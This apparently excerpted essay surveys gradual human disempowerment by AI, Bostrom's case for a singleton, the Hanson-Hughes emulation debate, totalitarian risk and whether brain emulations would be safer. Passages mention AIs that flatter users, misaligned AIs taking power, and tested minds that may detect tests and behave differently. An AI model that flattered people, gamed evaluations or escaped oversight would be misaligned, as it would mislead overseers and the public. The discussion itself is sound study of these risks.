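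## Could people lose power even if no machine set out to take it?

A company may replace its accountants with software simply because the software is cheaper. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, argued that enough ordinary decisions like this could take away people's influence over the economy, culture and the state, even if each AI did what its developers intended. They think this gradual disempowerment could be global and permanent. Selection for deceptive AIs would make the problem worse, but their argument doesn't depend on such selection.

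People influence large institutions by voting, buying and complaining, but also by being needed. An employer who mistreats skilled staff loses them to a rival, and a government that ruins its workers collects less tax. In a 2025 post, *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, Jan Kulveit argued that to the extent that civilisation serves people, it does so mostly because they are extremely useful to it. He concluded that it will probably serve them less once their thinking stops being useful.

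### What the economy, culture and the state need from people

People matter to the economy as workers and as customers. Suppose national income is 100, with 60 going to workers as wages and 40 to owners of property. Then AI takes over most jobs, national income doubles to 200, and total wages fall to 10. The share of income going to people who live on wages drops from 60% to 5%, so firms have much less to gain from making what those people want. Owners may also let AI do more of their buying and investing because it gets better results, so they too would make fewer of the choices that determine what gets produced.

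Culture spreads from person to person, and ideas and habits that ruin the people who hold them tend to die out. The Shakers, a Christian sect that forbade sex, had several thousand members in the United States in the mid-19th century and have only a handful now. AIs can write, recommend and repeat an idea without anybody having to live by it, so a harmful idea could last much longer. People would still have some control as the audience, but what they want depends partly on what they have already seen and read.

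States have needed people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Britain extended the vote to nearly all men in 1918, after millions of them had served in the First World War. In Petrograd the year before, soldiers whose officers had ordered them to fire on crowds joined the crowds instead, and the tsar fell within days. A government that relied on machines for its tax revenue, offices and weapons wouldn't have to worry about people refusing to cooperate. But people have also won rights without being needed in war. New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893 after a campaign of petitions.

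*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) explains how people might lose power inside an institution. If an algorithm can allocate money in seconds, a committee that takes a week looks like a bottleneck, and the institution removes it to save time, even if no official wants less human control. But institutions also keep some slow procedures on purpose. Many countries still use juries because people value having other citizens decide, although a judge alone would be quicker. How fast institutions remove human judgement would therefore depend on the law and public opinion as well as on the time saved.

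### How a loss in one system weakens the others

Kulveit complains that people who hear about one of these losses usually expect another system to make up for it. If automation takes away people's income, they expect the state to redistribute. If the state stops responding to people, they expect culture and democratic institutions to make it respond. If culture drifts, they expect some law or market to correct it. He considers each answer reasonable by itself, but says they overlook that the economy, the state and culture would all be relying less on people at the same time.

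These losses could combine if, for example, a town's main employer automated its factory. The former workers couldn't strike, because the factory would run without them. They could ask the government for support, but the company would now pay most of the region's taxes, so ministers would be reluctant to upset it. The workers could also try to win over public opinion, but they would have less money for campaigns, and much of what voters read would come from AI systems that other companies run for profit.

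The three systems would tend to fail together, much as a shared fault would affect every mind transfer. If each had an independent 80% chance of protecting people, all three would fail only 0.8% of the time. But if all three protect people only as long as people are needed, the chance of all three failing could be as high as 20%.

These connections could also help people keep their power. Voters who still have money and a free press can elect a government that protects both, and that protection makes it easier to elect such a government again. Kulveit and colleagues expect the losses to spread faster than people can repair them because demand for human labour will fall. This is a good reason if AI replaces people in nearly all work, but a much weaker one if people remain necessary for a substantial part of it.

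### Relative and absolute disempowerment

People suffer relative disempowerment if their share of wealth or influence shrinks, even if they live better than before. Something like this happened to the English landed aristocracy. Most landowners had little share in the enormous fortunes that industrialisation created, and over the following century they lost their control of Parliament, but many of their families are still rich. Absolute disempowerment is worse, because people can no longer secure even what they need to live. Something similar happened to horses in the United States. There were more than 20 million in the 1910s, but by 1960, after tractors and lorries had replaced them, only about three million horses and mules were left.

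A relative loss can become an absolute one if people and machines need the same things. Suppose a family's income doubles, but AI companies bid up the price of land and energy until everything the family needs costs three times as much. The family can now buy only two-thirds of what it used to. Kulveit and colleagues think this could lead to human extinction, since people need a lot of resources to live well. Aristocrats had votes, property and lawyers, and horses didn't, so the outcome depends largely on whether people keep their legal rights when they are no longer useful.

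*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that either kind of loss is permanent only if people have also lost every realistic means of reversing it. A city that lets AI run its buses has not disempowered anybody if its council can still change the routes or cancel the contract. But if nobody on the council understands the system, no other supplier exists, and the city would stop working without it, the council has formal authority that it cannot realistically use.

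### A state that lives on AI companies

A hypothetical country raises 100 billion a year, 70 billion of it from taxes on wages. If everybody goes on strike for a month, the government loses almost 6% of its annual revenue. Twenty years later it raises 200 billion, with 20 billion coming from taxes on wages and the rest in equal parts from four AI companies. A month's general strike now costs the government less than 1% of its annual revenue, and most services keep running. If one of the companies moves abroad, the government loses 22.5% of its revenue.

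Elections continue and still matter. A majority can vote for a party that promises everyone a share of the companies' profits, and a government that breaks the promise can lose office. But whichever party wins has to bargain with the companies, which can limit what it delivers by threatening to leave. Citizens have also lost much of what used to protect elections. In the old economy, a president who cancelled a vote risked a strike or a tax revolt that he couldn't withstand. In the new one, he could easily withstand either, and if his police were machines, he wouldn't have to worry about mutiny.

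*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) compares such a country to rentier states such as Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman, which live on income from oil or other resources instead of their citizens' labour. The comparison fits the loss of political influence better than it fits poverty, since Gulf governments spend heavily on their citizens but give them little say in government. Political scientists disagree about how far oil causes autocracy. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil in 1969 and has remained one. This is encouraging for countries that have strong institutions before AI revenue arrives, but Norway still needs its people to work, pay taxes and serve in its army, so its experience is only a partial test.

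The government might not get the money in the first place. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026) models countries that tax labour more heavily than capital. In its main scenario, automation raises the value the economy produces by 12% but shifts income towards capital. If public services grow with demand, automating more of the public sector makes the budget harder to balance in all but two EU countries. The model leaves out job losses, which would probably make matters worse.

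Foreign ownership adds another difficulty. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) considers a foreign company that runs a country's AI, charges local firms a tax-deductible licence fee, and books the profit elsewhere. A tax on robots misses this profit, and a corporate tax captures little of it once the economy has matured. Only a levy on AI revenue or a tax withheld from the licence fee captures it. If untaxed, the company keeps buying local shares until it owns about 70% of the country's capital. The levy reduces that share to roughly 50%, and the withholding tax reduces it to 40%. These figures come from a simulation, not a real country, but they suggest that if a government waits too long to tax the company, it may already own most of the economy.

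### Would everyone lose, or nearly everyone?

Tom Davidson, who studies how AI could concentrate power, doubts that this process would disempower all humans. In *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, he points out that if AIs earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are people. If AIs do earn wages, competition among copies may push their pay down to the cost of running them, as Hanson predicted for emulations, leaving them nothing to save. If they earn more than that, governments can tax them. He accepts that most people could lose out to a small group of owners, executives and officials, but he sees no good reason why that group would lose power too, unless its AIs were misaligned.

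Davidson also asks why a few dozen people running the leading companies and governments would compete until they had all lost control. Truthful AI advisers could warn them. These leaders would deal with one another repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier, and because the process is slow, they would have years to respond. Companies could put millions of AI researchers to work on correcting any remaining misalignment. Davidson guesses that disempowerment of all humans by well-aligned AIs is about a tenth as likely as either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

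Kulveit's post partly answers this by arguing that powerful AIs will probably belong to companies and governments, so they will serve the institution's interests, which may differ from those of the person at the top. British taxes, for example, go to His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, but the King has no say in how the government spends them. Similarly, an executive who tried to make her company's AI less profitable to protect her own authority might be replaced by someone who wouldn't.

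The history of the monarchy also supports Davidson, because kings noticed when they were losing power. Parliament fought a civil war against Charles I and executed him in 1649, and his son James II fled the country in 1688. Anyone who expects today's leaders to lose power quietly has to explain why they would resist less than those kings did.

Davidson tried to explain it himself. Perhaps hundreds of companies and several groups of countries compete, and people adopt beliefs that justify what competition rewards. They come to think that AIs deserve the future, or stop caring what happens in 20 years. Buyers prefer AIs that flatter them to AIs that warn them. Governments might want to stop but be unable to verify a deal. To verify it, one country's AI would have to inspect everything used to train the other's, and neither country would allow this for fear of leaks. He found this scenario coherent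 and more convincing than he had expected, but still unlikely.

The dispute makes less difference to most people than it seems to. If a few hundred people keep control and everyone else depends on their goodwill, nearly all of humanity has lost its power. Owning shares would help only as long as the state protected that ownership. People who lost their shares would find it harder to recover than workers who lose their savings now, because they couldn't go back to work if nobody needed workers.

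### Why people might fail to resist

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (August 2026), Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences objects that these scenarios treat people as onlookers. He complains that Kulveit and colleagues describe only feedback that makes the problem worse and pay little attention to how people interpret what is happening to them, form movements and fight back. He cites the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and the farm labourers who destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. More recently, Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 and won limits on the use of AI. He adds that many of the workers AI threatens are highly skilled, so they may organise better than earlier ones did.

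Kulveit and colleagues explain why resistance might fail, although Jedlička thinks they do so too briefly. Strikes lose their force once employers no longer need the strikers, and AI could make protests easier to contain by making surveillance and policing cheaper. A firm or country that holds back on AI also risks falling behind those that don't.

Jedlička's examples fit this account fairly well. The writers succeeded while studios still needed them to write scripts. The Luddites faced thousands of soldiers, and Parliament made machine-breaking punishable by death. Jedlička says the direct effect of such revolts was often short-lived. None of his cases shows people winning against an employer and a government that could both manage without them.

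People would therefore have to resist early, while others still needed their work but most of the harm was yet to come. Jedlička's most useful idea here is the "social singularity", a point at which people's expectations about advanced AI change how governments and companies develop it, before the technology arrives. Workers who fear losing their jobs in ten years can strike now. Such resistance would answer Kulveit and colleagues' argument if it happened on a large enough scale. But Jedlička doesn't try to predict when it might happen, and he accepts that disempowerment could continue for a long time before unrest interrupted it. He also warns that a failed revolt could strengthen the existing order.

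He expects countries to diverge as well. The European Union protects workers more than the United States does, and China's government controls companies more tightly. These differences make a single worldwide decline less likely, unless competition forces careful countries to follow careless ones. If keeping people in charge made a country fall another 1% behind its rival every year, its economy would be about 40% smaller than the rival's after 50 years. If it instead lost 5% once and then kept pace, it would stay 5% smaller and could probably accept that. Nobody knows which case is more realistic, and the answer may depend on how much human supervision slows down an economy that AI mostly runs.

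### What present figures can show

An obvious early sign to look for is a fall in workers' share of income. In the United States, their share of business output was above 60% for most of the second half of the 20th century. By the third quarter of 2025 it was 53.8%, the lowest since the series began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. But more than half of the fall happened between 2000 and the early 2010s, before companies could replace workers with chatbots. Economists have attributed the decline to older kinds of automation, production moving abroad, the growth of a few very profitable firms, and the way statisticians count software. The decline is consistent with the argument, but also with several other theories.

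Employment in the jobs most exposed to AI is a more specific test. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford used payroll records to compare American workers by age and occupation. In August 2025 they reported that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in these jobs had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed jobs since late 2022, and they have since found a wider gap. Older workers in the same occupations saw no similar fall. Critics point out that interest rates rose in 2022 and that technology firms cut back after hiring heavily during the pandemic. The Stanford researchers allowed for shocks that hit a whole firm, which answers part of the objection. In October 2025 the Budget Lab at Yale found no clear disruption to the American labour market as a whole since ChatGPT appeared. Both findings could be correct, because young people in a few occupations are a small part of the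 workforce.

Estimates of how many businesses use AI depend heavily on the survey question. The US Census Bureau found that about 4% of businesses were using AI in autumn 2023 and about 9% in mid-2025. Late in 2025 it began asking about AI use in any business function, not just in producing goods and services, and the figure nearly doubled. A shop that uses a chatbot to write advertisements counts the same as a company that lets AI decide whom to hire, although only the company has handed over any real authority.

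People can use AI heavily without losing power. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) distinguishes deferring to an AI from being disempowered by it. Following an AI's advice does harm if it leaves people with a distorted picture of reality or leads them to judge or act against their own values. The paper also predicts that people will compete with teams of humans and AIs before they compete with AIs working alone. If so, early job losses will often look like one worker losing out to another, and total employment may hardly change.

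None of these statistics measures how much influence people have. Governments could publish better measures, such as the share of their revenue that depends on wages, who owns the companies supplying their AI, and how often officials overrule its decisions. But a rise in overruling would be hard to interpret, since it could mean that officials were more alert or that the AI was making more mistakes.

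Jedlička thinks what the public believes caused lay-offs may matter more politically than the real cause. If voters blame AI for job losses caused by high interest rates, they may demand limits on AI years before it could replace most workers.

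## Why act deliberately instead of leaving the outcome to competition?

Bostrom sees two ways for people to keep competition from destroying what they value. They could prevent fitness-maximizing agents from arising, or change the fitness function so that eudaemonic agents do better. He argues that prevention would fail by itself, and that only a singleton could control the fitness function for long.

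Bostrom rejects two arguments for doing nothing. The first is that if fitness-maximizing agents win, they are fitter and so have a better claim to the world's resources. He replies that a plague that killed every mammal would also have proved fitter than its victims, and nobody would call that a good result. The second is that selection will favour the most efficient agents whatever people do. He replies that which agents do best depends on conditions that people can partly control, just as mowing a lawn favours short dandelions but raising the blade reduces their advantage.

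### Preventing harmful variants

Accidental changes are relatively easy to prevent. A technician could compare each copy of an emulation with the original before running it. Engineers could also encrypt the instructions of self-copying machines, so that a random error would almost certainly stop a machine from working instead of producing a new variant.

Exact copies can still become different from each other. If an emulation who loves music copies herself, and the copy spends a year among colleagues who think hobbies waste hardware, the copy may come to share their view. Adding a new mental ability may change what an emulation wants, and modules from different minds may do things together that none of them did alone. Bostrom concludes that a society might be able to prevent every harmful variant only by banning enhancement, individual experiments and new forms of organisation. He thinks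 such a static society would be bad in itself.

Perfect copying also wouldn't help if some of the first emulations already had the wrong preferences. Bostrom assumes that some people alive today would upload if they could, make many copies of themselves, and happily give up leisure to make more. Error-free copying would preserve those preferences, and he sees no practical and ethical way to remove such people from the population. A licensing authority might take the less drastic step of refusing to upload them, but even one mistake could defeat this policy, because a very rare trait can take over if its advantage lasts.

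Bostrom therefore treats prevention as a supplement, to be used when the harm is clear and the measure is ethical and requires few resources. His example is a law against building powerful AIs with goals hostile to human values. Such a law could make harmful variants rarer, but something else would have to stop the remaining ones from multiplying.

### Changing the fitness function

Laws and customs already help determine which kinds of organisation multiply. Companies, for example, spread partly because the law protects shareholders from their companies' debts. Bostrom proposes to adjust such conditions deliberately, so that eudaemonic agents always do best in some way of living, though not necessarily in every one. People benefit from wheat and bees, which don't compete with them for jobs or houses, and unfeeling machines could be just as useful. Only agents that reduced the total room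 for eudaemonic ones would need restraining.

A government could ban emulations from outsourcing their mental functions, but the ban would greatly reduce output. Bostrom prefers to tax outsourcing and subsidise minds that keep their functions together. Suppose an emulation saves 50 a month by renting a module to do its accounts, and 5 a month by renting one to choose its friends. With a monthly tax of 10 on each rental, it would keep the accounting module and go back to choosing its own friends.

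The tax would be easier to administer than the subsidy, because an inspector can check what an emulation rents but nobody knows how to tell whether it is conscious. A subsidy for conscious minds would have to rely on a disputed theory of consciousness, and it would reward whoever built the cheapest mind that met the official definition.

### Why markets might not be enough

Bostrom has three doubts about whether a free market would strike a sensible balance between enjoyment and investment among emulations. They concern property, values and public goods. A free market might work if emulations behaved as people do now. Governments don't usually need to subsidise fun, because people who value music and friendship spend time and money on them, and patient people can invest now to enjoy more later.

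A market protects eudaemonic agents only if their property is safe. If fitness-maximizing agents became far more powerful, they could take that property in a coup, through many small thefts, or by persuading governments to pass unfair laws. Agents of both kinds might steal, but Bostrom expects the more productive kind to gain on balance. Even perfect courts would protect only existing property, and since nobody owns the stars, the fastest colonisers could claim them.

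Values might also change over the generations. Suppose that in each generation 1% of eudaemonic agents lose interest in everything but growth, and 0.1% of fitness-maximizing agents make the opposite change. Even if both kinds multiplied equally fast, the eudaemonic share would eventually settle at about 9%. Bostrom suggests that emulations could use "safety pacts". Before altering its mind, an emulation would give somebody it trusted, perhaps a copy of itself, the power to reverse the change. This might catch a sudden mistake, but it would be less useful against values that shifted slightly in each of a hundred generations, because every new overseer would start from the values of its own time.

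Finally, the survival of eudaemonic agents may be a public good, meaning everyone who cares about it benefits whether or not they paid. Suppose a million people would each pay 100 to ensure that eudaemonic agents still exist in the distant future, and a fund could ensure it for 10 million, or 10 each. They would all be better off if they all paid. But each knows that one contribution of 10 won't decide whether the fund succeeds, so each has a reason to keep the money. People do give to conservation charities, so the fund would probably raise something, though much less than its supporters think the result is worth.

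### Why one country could not do it alone

A tax could solve these problems inside one country. Suppose a country has two groups of equal size, a fitness-maximizing group that grows by 10% a period and a eudaemonic group that grows by 6%. If nobody intervenes, the first group will be 3.7 times as large as the second after 35 periods. If the government instead takes 2% of the first group's wealth each period and gives it to the second, both groups grow by 8% and stay equal for as long as the tax lasts.

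But the tax stops selection only between the groups at home, not between countries. Suppose a rival country starts out as large as both groups together, has only fitness-maximizing inhabitants, levies no such tax and grows at 10% per period. It is about 1.9 times as large as the first country after 35 periods and more than six times as large after 100. The eudaemonic agents' share of the two countries' combined wealth falls from 25% at the start to 17% after 35 periods and 7% after 100.

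The tax causes only part of this gap. Without it, the rival would still be almost 1.6 times as large after 35 periods, because half of the first country's wealth began in the slower group. The tax widens the gap by permanently keeping half of the country's wealth in that group.

Bostrom concludes that a country that protects eudaemonic agents at the expense of growth will become marginal or extinct, or will abandon the policy. A government that expects to be too weak to defend itself in 35 periods has a reason to stop taxing now, so the policy could end, and the losses begin, long before any rival overtakes the country. Shulman makes a similar argument about countries that restrict superorganisms. If economies doubled every few weeks, a country without such restrictions could soon become powerful enough to disarm the others, and they might drop their own restrictions to prevent this.

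Bostrom also considers whether eudaemonic agents could survive an open fight for resources. In nature, the less efficient of two species that need the same resources usually dies out. But emulations could form alliances, and eudaemonic and fitness-maximizing agents could fight on the same side. Perhaps technicians could scan and alter minds to make promises of loyalty permanent. When war broke out, coalitions would bargain for new members, and some eudaemonic agents might join the winning side. They would then be permanently safe, because their allies could never betray them.

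Leaving the outcome to a war between competitors would be a terrible way to reach safety, since it depends on luck and on nobody using a weapon that kills everyone. The winning coalition would itself be a singleton, so Bostrom argues that people might as well create one directly and avoid the war.

### What a singleton could look like

*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton by two powers. It can prevent any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy, and it can control the main features of its territory, including taxes and how territory is divided. A singleton needs less government apparatus than the phrase "world government" suggests. A government of the whole Earth would not qualify if independent space colonies were within reach.

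A democratic world republic, a dictatorship or an extremely powerful machine could each be a singleton. The machine might act so rarely that people would not notice it in daily life. A singleton could even be a moral code that required its followers to treat one another better than outsiders. Once enough people followed the code and could recognize one another, everyone else would lose business and friends by ignoring it, so they would adopt it out of self-interest. All these forms could allow many different ways of life.

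Shulman described how rival powers might build a singleton out of a treaty. Each power would be wary of admitting the other's inspectors, who might steal military secrets, so he proposed joint teams of emulations, with copies from each power's own trusted lineage. The team would run inside a program that anyone could inspect and that protected its members from tampering. All members would receive the same sensory information, and each could independently alert the world to a violation. They could send only public messages too short to hide a code. Their hosts would also regularly return them to an earlier saved state, so they would forget anything else they had seen.

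Suppose two powers agree to limit the number of copies they create. A joint team enters a data centre, counts the copies, reports "within the limit", and is then reset to its state from that morning. The visiting power learns that its rival has kept the agreement, but not what the copies were working on. This would remove a serious obstacle to arms control, if the emulations existed and nobody could corrupt the program they ran in. But the team could count only the copies it could find, so each power would still have to worry about hidden data centres.

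Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton. He points to a long trend from small bands to chiefdoms, city-states, nations and international bodies. Better surveillance and lie detection might extend this trend, and so might a catastrophe that made the harm of disunity clear. Cryptography could work against it by making central control harder. The trend is less clear than he suggests, because large political units also break up. The United Nations had 51 members in 1945 and has 193 now, mainly because empires and federations dissolved.

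Keeping a singleton stable would also be difficult. If it sent colonists to other stars, it would have to control them across enormous distances. Bostrom suggests that it wait to send them until it could give every colonist a basic desire to obey its fundamental laws and to pass that desire on to any descendants. But he doubts that a free market could preserve values over the generations, and the singleton would have to preserve them for millions of years. He answers that its safety standards would rise with its technology until the chance of a defection was close to zero. That is possible, but if agents could preserve values so reliably, eudaemonic agents in a free market might be able to preserve their own.

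### The case for markets and law

In *The Hanson-Hughes Debate on "The Crack of a Future Dawn"*, Hanson and Hughes (2007) argued about how far anyone could regulate a population of emulations. Hughes wanted laws to protect workers from the pressure to become ever more productive. For example, the laws would limit work to 50 hours a week and require every emulation to spend at least 30% of its computing time on unpaid activities of its own. He argued that employers already prefer staff who work long hours and never join a union, and that societies have responded with labour laws.

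Hanson replied with the example of an emulation called John Smith, who wants to start a business that needs 10,000 workers. Hardware costs $1 a year for each worker, but the law sets a minimum wage of $100. Obeying the law would cost Smith $1,000,000 a year, while staffing the business with 10,000 secret copies of himself would cost $10,000 plus the cost of hiding the computers. The copies are unlikely to report him. To catch him, officials would have to inspect every computer that could run an emulation efficiently, or know how many workers it takes to make each product. And if even one country had no minimum wage, businesses like Smith's could move there.

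Hanson concluded that such a rule would require global governance, and Hughes agreed. Although they disagreed about most things, both therefore accepted Bostrom's point that local rules would fail, at least for wages.

Hughes was less troubled than Hanson by the inspections such a rule would need, because he expected enforcement to become cheap. He admitted he broke the speed limit every day driving to work but had received only two tickets in ten years. A tracker in every car could catch every speeding driver, and voters would then have to decide whether they wanted the limit. He thought they could make the same choice about emulations, weighing safety against privacy. He conceded that democracies sometimes destroy liberties and waste money on security.

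Hanson said he was not against regulation. Economists usually start with a world that has few rules, then add rules to see what changes. He objected that Hughes wanted to redistribute wealth without saying who was poor. Suppose a million copies of one worker each earn barely enough to pay for their hardware. Each copy is poor, but the clan as a whole may be rich. Taxing the copies to give money to biological humans would take from individuals who earn almost nothing and give to people with much higher incomes. Anyone designing a subsidy for eudaemonic agents would also have to decide whether to count individuals or clans.

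Hanson himself proposes relying on law instead of trying to control what machines want. In *Prefer Law to Values*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he compared a future with far more capable robots to choosing a country to retire in. Retired people have little work to offer, so they mostly want their neighbours to respect their property and don't need them to share their tastes. If robots kept the peace with people under the same law they used among themselves, people could live well on their investments in a world they no longer ran.

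In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, Hanson added that modest savings could buy a lot. If someone invested $1,000 at a return of 5% after inflation and her heirs left it alone for a century, it would grow to about $131,500, which would then pay about $6,600 a year without shrinking. At $1 a year per emulation, the figure in Hanson's example, that would run about 6,600 emulations indefinitely. The heirs might never outbid their rich neighbours for a sea view, but they wouldn't starve. Hanson pointed out that they might prefer neighbours with different values, since people who love mountains won't compete for the coast.

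This is a good answer to the fear that eudaemonic agents would die out, and it needs no world authority. But it depends on the robots applying the same law to everyone. In the 19th century, American courts protected settlers' titles to land, yet held that Native Americans could not sell their land to private buyers. The settlers could rely on property law among themselves while applying a different rule to people with less power. Hanson's point about tastes is also weaker when the neighbours want raw materials, because people who love the sea and people who love mountains both need energy.

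More recently, Hanson has worried that humanity has too little competition between cultures. In Nothing Human's *Robin Hanson on Cultural Evolution and Cultural Drift*, he calls cultural evolution humanity's superpower and says "we broke it". Many separate cultures used to rise and fall, so harmful customs tended to disappear along with the societies that adopted them. Now the world increasingly shares one culture, which he calls a historical anomaly in The Generalist's *Modern Meditations* (2025). If he is right, a singleton might remove the remaining rivals that could reveal its mistakes. Bostrom anticipated a similar problem and suggested that a good singleton would deliberately maintain a variety of societies, though the same authority would decide how much variety to permit.

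### The danger of permanent tyranny

If one state ruins its economy today, its people can emigrate, copy a more successful neighbour or welcome a foreign army. Bostrom says none of these would help under a bad singleton, and that surveillance and mind control might make such a regime permanent. *The Future of Human Evolution* ends with a similar warning. Bostrom also says there that proving a singleton is necessary would not settle which policies people should support now.

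The economist Bryan Caplan wrote about this danger in "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter in a 2008 book on global catastrophes. In a preview on Econlib (2005), he asked why totalitarian regimes have been short-lived. Hitler's lasted less than 13 years and ended in military defeat. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and China became less repressive after Mao. Caplan argued that such regimes last only if each leader hands power to an equally committed successor. But to avoid falling behind freer countries, they have to expose likely successors to outside influences that can weaken those successors' belief in the system.

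A world government would face no competition from freer countries. Caplan also thought that any technology that solved the succession problem would be dangerous. Emulation might solve it, because an emulated dictator would not age and could restart from a saved copy whenever his convictions weakened. Shulman added that a superorganism could supply one trusted police officer for every other resident, and that such a force could protect a liberal constitution or enforce a permanent tyranny.

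Econlib (2008) gives Caplan's guess that there is a 5% chance of a totalitarian world government emerging in the next thousand years and lasting for at least another thousand. This estimate covers futures with and without a move towards world government, so if such a move raises the risk, as he believed, the chance after one would be higher than 5%. He described a "particularly scary" scenario in which exaggerated warnings of catastrophe persuade people to unite the world, which opens the way to totalitarianism, but said he had never lost a night's sleep over it.

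Democracy might not be enough to protect people from a bad world government. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* argues that people could not escape one by moving away, and that voters would understand even less of what it did than they understand of national governments. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* gives some reason for hope, because a regime that wanted to last would first have to dominate much of the world, then eliminate outside competition, internal resistance and social change. But the founder of a well-intentioned singleton would already have dealt with the outside competition before any tyrant took over.

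People would have to compare the danger of competition with the danger of a singleton. Suppose competition has a 10% chance of destroying what people value, and a singleton would remove that danger but have a 5% chance of becoming a permanent tyranny. If both outcomes are equally bad, the singleton halves the risk, but it would double the risk if its chance of becoming a tyranny were 20%. Nobody knows either probability. People could also wait and create a singleton later, unless competition moved too fast, but they might never be able to undo a bad one.

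### Would something less than a singleton be enough?

In the tax illustration, the rival country pulls ahead because it has no slower-growing group and levies no tax to support one. If both countries contained the same two groups and agreed by treaty to make the same transfer, neither would fall behind, and each could keep its own army, courts and elections. Shulman's inspectors could check that both complied. Such a treaty might control the competition that matters without putting anyone in charge of the world.

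Bostrom could reply that a treaty strong enough to last would itself be a singleton, since he counts a stable alliance of leading powers as one. But this makes his conclusion much less dramatic, because if every arrangement that reliably controls worldwide competition is a singleton, it is almost true by definition that only a singleton can control it. The objections from Caplan and the Cato Institute apply mainly to a central government with power over everything, and Bostrom's argument doesn't show that people would need one.

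A treaty could also survive some countries refusing to join. Suppose its members start with 95% of the world's wealth and grow at 8% per period, while one outside country starts with 5% and grows at 10%. That country would need about 160 periods, or 22 doublings of its own economy, to catch up. If its economy doubled every ten years, this would take about 220 years, giving the members plenty of time to respond with sanctions or trade restrictions. If it doubled every three weeks, as an emulation economy might, they would have about 15 months.

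Slower copying would therefore help even if the same traits kept their advantage. With weekly copying, a trait with a 5% advantage could spread from 1% of emulations to half in less than two years, while with yearly copying that would take 94 years. People could use the extra time to notice the change and agree on a response. Expensive hardware might slow copying without any law. If hardware were cheap, a country that limited copying would face the same problem as one that taxed growth, because its rivals could copy faster.

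A larger rival is also less dangerous if defence is easier than attack. Suppose an attacker needs three times the defender's resources to win. A country that grows at 10% per period takes about 60 periods to gain that advantage over one that grows at 8%. If both run out of new resources to exploit after 50 periods, the faster country will be only 2.5 times as large, and the slower one can keep its eudaemonic agents indefinitely. The slower country avoids conquest, though it loses its share of anything nobody owned at the start. If growth continues, however, a defensive advantage only delays the attack.

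*Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* makes a related objection to Bostrom's later proposal for global surveillance to prevent catastrophes. It argues that dangerous technologies usually have narrower antidotes, and that one invention can reduce the danger of another. For instance, better locks on data centres might do more than a world police force to stop fitness-maximizing agents from stealing hardware. But locks wouldn't help against a rival that legally grew faster.

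The need for deliberate action depends on how much a good life slows growth. The illustration assumes that eudaemonic agents grow at 6% while their competitors grow at 10%, which is a large gap. If the transfer reduced a country's growth only from 10% to 9.9%, an untaxed rival would take about 760 periods to become twice as large, so the country could tolerate the difference for a very long time without any agreement.

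## Would it be safer to build brain emulations first?

Some people who expect machines to outcompete humanity hope that people can keep up by becoming software. An emulation would start with a human's values, so if emulations arrived before human-level AI, nobody would have to work out how to give good values to a machine built from scratch. But emulation research might help AI companies long before it produced a working emulation, and AI will probably arrive first anyway.

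### Joining the competition

The neuroscientist Randal Koene agrees with Bostrom that selection acts on every kind of mind, but he wants people to compete instead of trying to change what competition rewards. In *Embracing competitive developments*, Koene argues that the minds that eventually fill most of the universe will be those that can adapt to many environments. Human brains evolved to spread genes in only one, the Earth's biosphere. But people care more about their thoughts and experiences than about their DNA, so Koene wants the pattern of a person's mind to be able to survive without the original brain. He calls such a mind substrate-independent, meaning that it could run on brain tissue, a computer or later hardware.

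Koene counts six possible routes to such minds and considers whole brain emulation the most conservative, because it copies what the brain already does. Once engineers could access every operation in an emulated mind, they could try small changes, even to what the mind finds rewarding, and keep the ones that worked.

He thinks this is more realistic than building an AI with permanently friendly values. Building such an AI would take more global cooperation than he expects, and he doubts that a machine could learn and adapt while its goals never changed. People already live in what he calls a balance of intelligence among the members of one dominant species. If people could change substrate, they could improve themselves as machines improved and keep a balance with them.

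The present balance depends on limits on brains that emulation would remove. Even the cleverest person has only one brain, which runs at about the same speed as everyone else's, and can't buy another. An emulation with a thousand times as much money as its neighbour could run a thousand copies of itself, so a balance among emulations would depend on how evenly they shared the hardware. They would also face pressure to give up whatever didn't help them compete, which Koene accepts as a fact of nature. He also warns that most changes to a human mind could endanger its survival. A mind that could rewrite its own drives might lose any reason to act, and competitors would replace it. Careful people would therefore change slowly, and some would fall behind others who took risks and were lucky.

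### Choosing and testing the first emulations

Another hope is that emulations would be trustworthy because they were once people. Even *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, an essay on LessWrong, grants that a faithful emulation would be a mostly safe advanced AI. An emulated person might become much more intelligent by modifying their own mind, then prevent anyone from building an AI that would kill everybody. Salamon and Shulman's talk, *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, made the more modest claim that emulation is "not a stable resting point" but might help people build safe AI.

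An emulation's human origin doesn't guarantee good values, since every tyrant has been human. One reader commented on the essay that very unequal societies have rarely treated their weaker members well, and that enhanced emulations would create a large new inequality.

Shulman advised selecting, testing and cultivating the earliest emulations. Developers might begin with volunteers who had a long record of honesty, perhaps including some who had given up power when they could have kept it. To test an emulation, developers could run it through hundreds of staged situations, restarting it from the same saved state each time, as a superorganism would, so that it never remembered an earlier test. Emulations that passed could live and work among people for years, making friends and gaining a stake in society, before anyone relied on them for anything dangerous.

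An emulation that would abuse its position in 1% of tempting situations has only about a 0.7% chance of passing 500 independent tests. But, as with AI systems, tests could easily miss a much rarer fault, and they work only if the emulation can't tell a test from real life. A clever person who knew she was an emulation might suspect that any sudden offer of unlimited power was a test.

The developers would also need to know whether the emulation was a good enough copy, but the McGovern Institute reports that scientists don't agree on what "good enough" would mean. Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex "Fidelity" Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, propose testing what a model can do to help decide which details to keep.

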